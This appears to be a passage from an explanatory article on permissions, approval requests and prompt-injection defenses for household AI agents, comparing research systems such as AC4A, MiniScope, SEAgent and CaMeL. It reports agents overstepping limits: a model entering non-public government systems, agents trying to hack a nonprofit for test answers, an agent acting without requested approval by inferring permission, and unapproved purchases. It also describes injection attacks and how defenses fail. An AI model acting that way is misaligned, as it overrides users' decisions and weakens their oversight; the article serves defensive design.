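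Difficult tasks seem to make agents more likely to overstep. Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service after it had trouble finding public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. In October, Trajectory Labs gave agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task and often told them to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Some tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, looking for test answers that didn't exist.

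Few people give a personal agent orders like that, but many want a table at a full restaurant. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* reports that the booking service Resy banned a New York investor after Instinct checked for tables "hundreds of times every hour". An owner could avoid this by limiting the number of attempts.

### Who pays for the mistake

The investor lost his Resy account because of something his agent did, and users will often bear the financial losses too. According to The Geek, Instinct's terms let it act on a user's behalf in ways that can create binding agreements. Meta's terms similarly hold users responsible for what Muse does.

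US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. But use is "unauthorized" only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone who gave an agent their card has given it some authority, so the bank may refuse a refund. In 2025 the NZ Herald described Visa's and Mastercard's policies on agents as a work in progress that might need a test case. Benning may not be able to seek a card refund anyway, because an order paid for with store credit leaves no card payment to dispute.

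The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, contains a rule on errors. Section 10 lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which includes an ordinary online checkout. Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 10. They can undo the order under this rule if:

- the checkout gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error;
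- they promptly tell the shop about the error and that they didn't mean to be bound;
- they take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the shop asks;
- they haven't used the goods or benefited from them.

A shop can't remove this right in its terms. But the right fits Benning's case poorly, because it covers errors "made by the individual", and Instinct made this one. She could argue that the agent was only her tool, so its error counts as hers. The Act's official commentary does call an electronic agent a tool, but mainly to explain why its user is responsible for the results. Even if a court accepted her argument, the shop had probably offered a chance to correct the order, which Instinct clicked past, since most checkouts show the basket before the final click.

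When this rule doesn't apply, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, it is usually harder to get out of a contract because of a mistake the other side had no reason to notice. Section 14 adds that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Benning could still argue that Instinct had no authority to buy anything, but hardly anyone will go to court over a purchase as small as a bikini.

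I think the company that makes the agent should usually pay for unapproved purchases. The shop can't tell that an order is a mistake, and the user may learn of it only from the confirmation email. The company can see errors across all its users and fix their cause. Instinct's maker could probably afford the refunds. If 0.1 percent of the $1 billion spent through Instinct each year went on unapproved purchases, refunding them would cost $1 million, and Globes reports that the company raised $1 billion in September.

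Some users would claim refunds for things they had approved and then regretted. The company could check the harness's log to see whether the user had pressed the approval link, instead of relying on the user's memory or the agent's explanation. Refunds would not help Mac, because his employees have already seen his bank balances.

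## Approval requests: how often an agent should ask

A log can record that a user pressed the approval link, but not whether they read the request. Many users probably don't read it. Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, while its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the figure at 93 percent.

Each extra approval request gives the user another chance to catch a mistake, but it may also make them less likely to read the next request.

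### Why people approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users have it, because a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists files, so users might reject more plans even if they read every request.

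An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, caught it. The classifier in auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

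The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain that drop, but not why they approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. Some may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment that wasn't theirs. Asking less often would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

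Many users also stop the requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and only three read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

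*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that mistakes these approvals for trust may give the agent more freedom when its user has stopped reading the requests.

### What may differ in a household

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where an agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. A household agent that takes 20 actions a day and asks only about the five irreversible ones would take ten days to make 50 requests. Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions, so it can't show whether attention also fades over ten days.

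Household requests are often easier to judge, too. Most people know whether they want to text Sam Adeyemi, while even a programmer may struggle to tell what a long shell command does. People also have more reason to care about their own front door than about a test environment.

A programmer is usually at the computer when an approval request arrives, but a parent may see one on their phone while cooking and approve it just to dismiss it.

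### Predicting the user's answer

If someone keeps giving the same answers to approval requests, software could learn them and stop asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well this works in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 adults in the US to help train an imaginary personal assistant.

Each participant answered 20 permission questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service, a bank or a lighting control. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't require.

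The researchers combined two ways of predicting a decision. The first, collaborative filtering, works like a film recommendation. If people who usually give the same answers as Ana refused to give a tax service their social security number, the software predicts that Ana will refuse too.

The second method uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt includes Ana's earlier decisions, her age group, education and gender, what she has said about privacy and AI, and the first method's most confident predictions. The model predicts whether Ana will allow the new request and gives a confidence score. The researchers tested this method on questions they had held back.

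| | Requests the model answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's history | 100% | 85.1% |
| With the user's history, only when confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Without the user's history | 100% | 66.9% |

To reach 94.4 percent accuracy, the stricter version of the assistant had to skip 74.1 percent of the decisions. Out of 100 requests, it would answer about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

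Without a user's history, the model was right 66.9 percent of the time. Approving every request would have been right slightly more often, because participants allowed sharing in 69 percent of the test decisions. But it would also have granted every request that users wanted to refuse, while the model granted about 31 percent of them. When the model had a user's answers to just one to four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7 percent.

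Accuracy also gives equal weight to two different kinds of mistake. Wrongly refusing a request stops the agent from doing something its user would have allowed, which is annoying but usually easy to fix, while wrongly granting one lets through something the user didn't want. With the full history, the model granted 15.2 percent of the requests users would have refused and refused 14.8 percent of those they would have allowed.

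Because people allowed more requests than they refused, this works out to about five wrongful permissions and ten wrongful refusals per 100 decisions. About one in 14 of the permissions the model granted was unwanted. At that rate, an agent given 20 automatic permissions a day would get at least one unwanted one on most days. A company that uses such a model should require higher confidence to grant a permission than to refuse one.

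Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of decisions, participants had asked to be consulted next time. The results therefore don't show whether the model can recognize when people want to decide for themselves.

The study also tested only decisions about sharing data, such as whether a shop could have someone's address, and not decisions about actions, such as whether the agent should place an order. Of the eight subject areas, the model was least accurate on the smart home, at 80.1 percent, even though the only tool there controlled lights. For payment details, the model refused 87.5 percent of the requests that users would have allowed. This is safer than granting too many, but it would make a shopping assistant frustrating to use.

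Even perfect predictions would reproduce users' mistakes. When participants wrongly believed a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time.

### How often should an agent ask?

The first reason for an agent to ask less often is that requests take up the user's time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) argues that with frequent requests "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Some users can't easily respond, for example because they are driving or have a tremor that makes it hard to press a small button. If the agent cancels every action they don't approve within three minutes, it will rarely finish anything for them.

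The case for more requests is that people can't foresee everything a broad permission covers. Matt Robb didn't expect "Allow Always" to include sending his address to a buyer. A rule learned from past decisions has the same weakness. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study usually shared data for travel, health and the smart home but refused to for shopping, finance and social apps. The model applied the participant's habits from one group of uses to the other and was right only 49 percent of the time.

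*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly criticizes systems that apply one decision to all future cases. Anthropic's classifier sometimes does this. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

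The classifier also lacks some information it would need in a household. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tools' results so that instructions planted in them can't influence it. If a user asked the agent to "tell Sam" something and the agent texted Sam Whitlock, the classifier wouldn't see that the address book also lists Sam Adeyemi.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents often forced users to choose between constant approval requests and very little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action that required permission. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

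Claude's "Needs approval" setting seemed to offer a middle option, but Claude once created an email draft under that setting without requesting approval. Its stated explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose the same setting for a door lock would expect a request every time.

Wang and colleagues want to keep people involved, although they agree that current approval requests work badly. Of the 21 products they examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, and none relies on a language model alone to decide what is safe. They argue that companies have learned from experience that people are more reliable.

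This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because companies may also use approval requests to keep development costs low and shift responsibility to the user. The product count is also from April, and Anthropic has since made automated review the default. The paper's point that a model can't supply information only the user has is more convincing.

Wang and colleagues answer the objection that people can't keep up with so many requests by noting that browser security warnings once had the same problem. Researchers improved those warnings by simplifying the language, showing fewer of them and making the safe choice automatic. Wang and colleagues also note that choosing "always allow" steadily widens an agent's permissions, and that only two of the products had any way to narrow them again.

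Considering each kind of action separately resolves much of this disagreement. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to approving each review himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A household could similarly let an agent control the lamps without asking but require approval for messages and purchases.

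Even some messages don't need an approval request. If the user regularly texts their brother about dinner, the agent could send those texts without asking each time. The harness should ask about new recipients, and also whenever the address book returns more than one match. Asking only about new recipients wouldn't catch the text to the wrong Sam, because the brother was the person the user texted most. The best time to ask is right after the user gives the instruction, when they still have Sam in mind. Wang and colleagues recommend asking early like this to avoid interrupting people later.

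### What a request should say

A good approval request states what the agent will send, who will receive it and what will happen as a result. "Continue?" is a poor request because the user can't tell what they are agreeing to. These invented examples show the difference.

| Action | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | "Continue?" | "Text Sam Adeyemi (work) now: 'I'll be late tomorrow.' You can't take it back once he has read it." |
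| Buying a swimsuit | "Complete checkout?" | "Order the blue swimsuit from the same shop for $60 of store credit? The shop doesn't accept returns." |
| Running a home script | "Run 'Welcome home'?" | "Unlock the front door and turn off the alarm?" |

The harness can fill in the recipient and text from the tool call, as in the Muse example, and add a fixed sentence about whether the user can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable.

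Some evidence suggests that better wording helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent's request to send `report.csv` to the auditor looks fine, but the file contains the full invoice data.

Each volunteer used one of four versions of the request.

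| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

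The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Even with the short description, they refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands mixed in with ordinary ones. The tasks were different, but a household is more like Anthropic's experiment because nearly all of its requests will be harmless.

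Detailed requests also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds each, approving 20 actions a day would take about 11 minutes, while approving only the five irreversible ones would take less than three. Three minutes seems reasonable for an agent that saves its owner half an hour, but 11 would use up a lot of the time saved.

The buttons on a request also affect what people approve. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a prototype that offered narrower permissions, and participants granted these 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests. A household agent could offer "Always for texts to Sam Adeyemi" instead of "Always".

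A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task when a user denies a request. If a seller won't let the agent email their address to a buyer, the agent might try to text it instead. Separate buttons for "Try another way" and "Don't share my address" would make the answer clear.

### Approval by voice

A smart speaker without a screen can ask a short question well. "Text Sam Adeyemi from work that you'll be late tomorrow?" takes a few seconds to say, and the surname lets the user notice if the agent has picked the wrong Sam. A basket of 12 groceries is harder to confirm because reading out the items and prices could take half a minute, and the listener can't glance back at the third item.

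When an agent asks for approval through a speaker, everyone nearby hears the question. Few people would want it to ask about sending test results to a clinic while they have guests. The speaker could announce only that a request is waiting, and the agent could send the details to the owner's phone.

An agent also can't easily tell who answered. A "yes" could come from a child, the television, or someone talking to another person in the room. Asking the user to say "send the text" would prevent many accidental approvals, but a child can say that too. Voice recognition helps, although a recording might fool it. Each person also needs their own limits. A teenager might reasonably turn up the heating but shouldn't be able to spend money from a parent's card.

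One practical rule is to let people approve by voice what they could already do by hand in that room. Anyone in the living room can switch on the lamp, so it matters little who approves it. Unlocking the front door is different, because someone outside could shout approval through an open window. Requests to unlock the door, make purchases or send messages in the owner's name should go to the owner's phone.

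This wouldn't suit someone who uses a speaker because they can't easily use a phone. They could choose a few trusted contacts in advance and have the speaker read each message back before sending it. They might ask a relative to approve larger purchases, but the relative could then see and stop those orders.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of voice assistants wanted control but disliked frequent requests. A spoken request is especially hard to ignore because it interrupts everyone in the room. If nobody answers, the smart speaker should not act, and should send the request to the owner's phone instead of repeating it aloud.

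## Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce some limits on an agent whatever the model writes. These limits hold even if the user approves a request without reading it or the model follows malicious instructions in the text it reads. They are harder for attackers to get around, but they also stop the agent from finishing some errands its user wanted done.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

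Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with three properties:

- It can read private data, such as a mailbox.
- It reads untrusted content.
- It can send information to the outside world.

An email agent usually has all three properties, which is Fowler's main objection to such agents. The third is hard to remove completely. An agent with no messaging tool can still leak data if it can load an image from the web, because an attacker can tell it to put the data in the image's address.

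Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker needs only one that gets through. Models have become much more resistant since he wrote this in June 2025, but nobody has shown that any model resists every attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a rule for developers almost a year before Muse launched. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's example of an email agent shows how to remove each property.

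| Property | In an email agent | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Processes untrusted input | It reads mail from anyone | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| B. Reaches private data or sensitive systems | It can search the inbox | It works in a test environment without private data |
| C. Changes something or communicates externally | It can send mail | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

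Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also includes changing things. Gemini could open the windows in the calendar attacks without sending any data out, so only Meta's version covers that case.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check, because nothing else would stop the attacker's text from taking effect.

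Matt Robb's Muse had all three properties. It read messages from strangers, had access to his home address and could reply. Meta might count "Allow Always" as his approval, but he never saw the message that gave out his address.

The rule has gaps, some of which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, and a user may approve a request without reading it. It also applies to one session at a time, so an agent that saves a planted instruction to memory can carry it into a session that looks safe. Someone also has to decide what counts as sensitive, and a developer who leaves out heating could let an agent read strangers' messages and control the boiler without supervision.

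### Permission for one month of a calendar

The Rule of Two applies to whole capabilities, but an owner may want to grant only part of one. For example, an agent that checks whether its user is free in June doesn't need to see July. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource, such as June 2026 in the calendar, combined with an action, such as reading. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year includes its months and days.

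Suppose the user has let the agent read January, and it asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February:

1. AC4A intercepts the call before it reaches the calendar.
2. A function written for the calendar works out what the call needs, which is permission to read 46 days.
3. A second function subtracts what the user has granted. The first 15 days of February remain.
4. AC4A blocks the call because something remains, and its dashboard displays the missing permission.

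The subtraction must return everything the call needs that the user hasn't granted. The paper wrongly says the check is safe as long as the function returns nothing outside the original need. A function that always returned an empty result would meet that condition and allow every call.

AC4A applies the same permissions when the agent uses a browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts the agent isn't allowed to use. This helps with the browser route that Google's ban on unlocking leaves open. But AC4A hides only what someone has listed, and a site redesign can break the list.

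Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could book a particular flight only after the user allowed that booking, and it needed separate permission to read the credit card. The browser version of the booking took four permissions, which is a lot of work for one flight. The demonstrations show that the blocks work, but they don't measure how many tasks an agent completes.

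A user can let a language model grant the missing permissions automatically. The paper calls this mode "YOLO" and acknowledges that it provides no security beyond a log.

Sharma and Grossman also say that AC4A "cannot ensure that the *correct* action is performed". If a user lets the agent change Thursday's calendar to move a dentist appointment, the agent can delete Thursday's job interview instead. The permission lasts until someone removes it, so the agent could also delete the interview a week later if it hasn't happened yet.

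Limits on amounts are awkward too. To allow purchases under $200, a developer has to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. Keeping the heating between 16 and 21 degrees would presumably need the same workaround, so setting the range on the thermostat is simpler.

### Asking for fewer permissions

Even a careful owner may have to grant more access than a task needs, because the connector requests it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the access that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the minimum their tools required. It counted methods, which are single operations such as reading or deleting a message.

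| Connector | Methods requested | Methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| Claude, Gmail | 32 | 32 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and calendar events, although the interface described the connectors as read-only. This may have changed since 2025. Agents can make the problem worse by choosing more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did so more than 30 percent of the time.

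Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. MiniScope applies it to each request. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and ordinary software finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. In mathematical terms, it sets x to 1 for each scope it grants and 0 for the others, then minimizes

cost₁x₁ + cost₂x₂ + … + costₙxₙ

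while making sure that at least one granted scope allows each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always minimize an agent's access. Suppose an agent needs to make two calls. One scope allows the first call and three other methods, a second allows the second call and three different ones, and a third allows both calls and four other methods. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would grant eight methods, while the third scope alone would grant six. More than one scope can authorize 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods, so such choices are common.

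MiniScope then asks the user to allow the scopes once, for the session or always. It keeps the real login details away from the agent and checks every call before passing it on. If a planted instruction in an email adds a deletion to the agent's plan, MiniScope sends the user a new request for permission to delete.

In tests with invented requests for ten real services, the checks made tasks take 1 to 6 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail use, and 18 to 60 percent of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. They expect the agent to complete ordinary tasks as well as it would without the checks, because its plan stays within its permissions, but they didn't measure completion.

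The cost formula has a weakness in a household because it counts methods, so a scope that allows two kinds of deletion looks safer than one that allows three kinds of reading. Developers can choose different costs, but somebody then has to decide how bad each action is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of permissions could have the same cost even if one exposes the user's contacts and the other their calendar.

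The larger limitation is that MiniScope can't control what happens within a scope. Once the user allows the agent to send mail, an attacker can redirect that mail, or the agent can write to the wrong Sam by mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest also checking the recipient, but left this out of the basic design because it would mean more approval requests.

### Labels that follow information

Mandatory access control subjects a program to central rules that it cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, a version for agents. SEAgent labels every tool by what the tool acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is and what kind of information it returns. These labels for a home are invented but use the paper's categories.

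| Tool | Acts on | Action | Sensitivity | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read texts | Something external | Read | Moderate | Unfiltered, personal |
| Switch a lamp | Something physical | Write | Low | Trusted, general |
| Unlock a door | Something physical | Execute | High | Trusted, general |

SEAgent also tracks where information has gone during the current request. One of its rules blocks any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered outside information has reached the agent. After reading a stranger's text, the agent could therefore switch on a lamp but not unlock a door. The rule applies whether or not the text looks suspicious, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker get around it.

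Another rule stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. A similar rule for Slack could have kept Shane Mac's bank balances out of his company's channel. SEAgent also tracks information that one agent passes to another, and his balances may have reached the channel that way.

SEAgent clears the agent's working text after each request but stores past messages and tool results with a record of where they came from. If the agent later retrieves a stranger's text, the restrictions apply again.

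Ji and colleagues tested protection on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They tested usefulness on 214 tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank.

| | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
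| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |

SEAgent's zero attack success rate is impressive, but its small loss of usefulness was measured on a different set of tasks. An agent that refused to do anything after reading an email would also resist every planted instruction. The study doesn't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary errands SEAgent would still complete, which matters because many household errands begin with reading something.

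The memory system may also make the agent less accurate. In a separate comparison, average correctness across all tasks was 68 percent with the system switched on and 73 percent for the unprotected agent, so Ji and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usability. But on two-tool tasks, such as looking up a contact and texting them, correctness was 50 percent with the system on and 74 percent for the unprotected agent.

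SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks in the first comparison. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent these errors. That would be a mistake, because anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant instructions there.

SEAgent is also built on the assumption that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. Summer Yue's deleted inbox and Annica Benning's unapproved swimsuit apparently involved no attacker, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. Some rules can be set to ask the user instead of blocking the action, but the user can then choose "Always allow this pattern". This creates a permanent exception that could become as broad a problem as Robb's.

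### Planning before reading

Blocking every sensitive action after an agent has read untrusted content also blocks legitimate tasks. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, allows some of them by using one model to plan the task and another to read the untrusted content. Willison (2023) proposed this split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and CaMeL adds checks on the information that passes between the system's parts.

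Suppose a user says, "Text the plumber that I'll be home at three. His number is in my last email." The planning model sees this request but never the email. It writes a short program:

```
email  = get_last_email()
number = quarantined_reader("Find the plumber's number", email,
                            answer_type = PhoneNumber)
send_text(to = number, text = "I'll be home at three.")
```

Software called an interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It gives the email to the quarantined reader, a second model that has no tools and must return a phone number. The interpreter tags that number with its source and checks the tag against the user's policies before sending the text message. A policy might allow texts to saved contacts but require approval for a number that came from an email.

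If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for deleting mail. But the email can still make the model that reads it return the wrong number. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can change a value but can't issue instructions to the planning model.

In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text made the model reading the message return the attacker's ID instead, so CaMeL gave the attacker access even though every step of its plan was correct. A policy restricting where the ID may come from could have prevented this, but the homeowner would then have had to check the daughter's ID too.

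Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports that CaMeL's developers claim it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. They also admit that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defense he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but says anything requiring users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

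The separation creates extra work for developers, because the planner has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a later paper on similar designs, found that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. They only have to do this once for each set of tools.

Missing facts are harder to deal with. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that planning everything at the start works surprisingly well for agents that operate a computer. But the number of possibilities the planner has to prepare for grows exponentially with the number of important details the request leaves out. For example, ten unknown yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways (2^10).

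A system can plan again after a failure, but it has to be careful about what information the planner receives. *Kaer* (2026) gives its planner only standard failure messages, with no text from the untrusted agents that carry out the plan. The system solved eight of 14 test tasks. The others typically required information found during the task, such as where the data was. In a variant that gave the planner free text, that text became the more effective route for attackers.

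Planning also costs money. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the planning model's standard plans cost an average of $0.33 per task, and a more elaborate method cost $0.59. At $0.33 each, ten errands a day would cost about $100 a month. The tasks were done on a computer desktop, so setting a thermostat should be cheaper.

CaMeL does not protect against a planner that misinterprets the user's request. If the user means Sam Adeyemi and the planner chooses Sam Whitlock, the text message still satisfies every policy because Whitlock is a saved contact.

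### When Priya lands

A household request could easily involve all of these problems. Suppose a resident is expecting a friend to stay and tells an always-on agent, "When Priya texts that she has landed, set the heating to 20 degrees and unlock the side door."

| Property | In this request |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The text, which could come from a forged number or from someone holding Priya's phone |
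| Sensitive access | The heating, the lock and the resident's messages |
| Outside effect | The boiler comes on and the side door unlocks |

Even if no attacker interferes, the request itself contains a mistake. Priya may land an hour or more before she reaches the house, so an agent that followed it exactly would leave the door unlocked until she arrived.

Each proposal would treat the request differently.

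| Proposal | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Rule of Two | The agent needs approval because it has all three properties |
| AC4A | With permission for this lock and thermostat, the agent can operate both but no other door |
| MiniScope | The user approves the narrowest scope available, which might cover every lock in the house |
| SEAgent | The rule against acting on outside text blocks the unlocking, and the heating too if its label is moderate or high |
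| CaMeL | The text can't add steps, but a forged text opens the door unless a policy prevents it |

None of them would notice that Priya was still at the airport. The request needs a different design, which could look like this:

```
WHEN A TEXT ARRIVES FROM PRIYA'S SAVED NUMBER
  (runs once, expires at midnight)

  landed = quarantined_reader("Does this say Priya has landed?",
                              answer_type = yes or no)

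  if landed is yes:
      set_temperature("hallway", 20)
      notify_resident("Priya's text says she has landed.")

THERMOSTAT
  accepts only 16 to 21 degrees from the agent

SIDE DOOR
  not part of this rule
  resident approves unlocking when Priya is at the door
```

The software writes this rule from the resident's request, before any text arrives. Priya's message can only produce "yes" or "no", and anything unclear counts as "no". The message can't change the temperature, choose another device or add a recipient. If the agent gets the temperature wrong for some other reason, the thermostat still rejects any setting outside its range.

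An attacker could still turn a "no" into a "yes" by forging a text. The reader could also simply misread a real one, such as "I landed the job!" from Priya. Either way, the heating would warm the hallway of an empty house to 20 degrees. That wastes some money, but the notification gives the resident a chance to turn the heating off.

The design gives up some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive. If Priya writes, "Flight canceled, coming by train at nine", the heating stays as it is and the resident has to make a new plan. The designs described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) make the same trade, deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

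Unlocking the door needs the resident's separate approval because a forged text shouldn't be enough to open it. When the bell rings, the resident can call Priya or look at the porch camera before approving a request such as "Unlock the side door for five minutes?" Approving it because of the text alone would be no safer than letting the agent act on the text. Google's Home MCP doesn't let the agent unlock the door, so the resident would use the lock's own app.

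If the agent does unlock the door, it should also lock it again. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with software that checks a whole plan before the agent uses any tool. They write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule for the door could read:

Always(unlocked(side door) ⇒ Eventually(locked(side door)))

The software would reject a plan that had no step for locking the door and return it to the planner for repair. But "eventually" has no deadline, so a plan that locked the door days later would pass. The lock also needs a timer, and a sensor to detect whether the door is ajar.

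### Settings for one household

The table applies these proposals to an invented household with two adults, one child and an agent that works while they are out. The settings are judgment calls and don't come from any of the papers.

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Allowed within a limit: no login codes or reset links | Codes and links open other accounts |
| Drafting | Allowed | Nobody else sees a draft until someone sends it |
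| Sending to a known contact | Allowed within a limit: one person, no attachments, and only if the name matches one contact | An attacker can't choose a new recipient, and the agent has to ask which Sam |
| Sending to a stranger | Ask first | Private information could leave for good |
| Deleting mail | Not offered | Archiving tidies the inbox and is easy to undo |
| Buying | Ask first, however the agent pays | Some shops refuse returns, and store credit is money too |
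| Lights | Allowed for lamps, but not for smart plugs | A wrong lamp is easy to fix, but a plug might power a freezer |
| Heating | Allowed within a limit: 16 to 21 degrees | The range prevents frozen pipes and a dangerously hot bedroom |
| Locks | Unlocking not offered | Opening the lock's app takes about as long as answering an approval request |
| Cameras | Not offered | The footage would leave the house, and visitors haven't agreed to that |

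Another household might choose differently. Someone who can't easily reach the door or use the lock's app might set unlocking to "ask first". A person who lives alone could reasonably let the agent watch the porch camera for parcels.

Today's products may not offer all of these settings. Limiting messages to known contacts requires software to check each recipient, and keeping the heating within a range requires it to check the requested temperature. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these checks from deciding which tools an agent can see. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control access to tools but don't authorize each call by default, so the maker of a personal agent would have to add that check.

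Rows that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that reads mail and controls the heating has all three of Meta's properties, even though the household allows both actions within limits. Using separate agents for mail and the home, each with its own memory, is safer. The rule for Priya can still connect her messages to the heating, because only a "yes" or "no" passes between the two agents.

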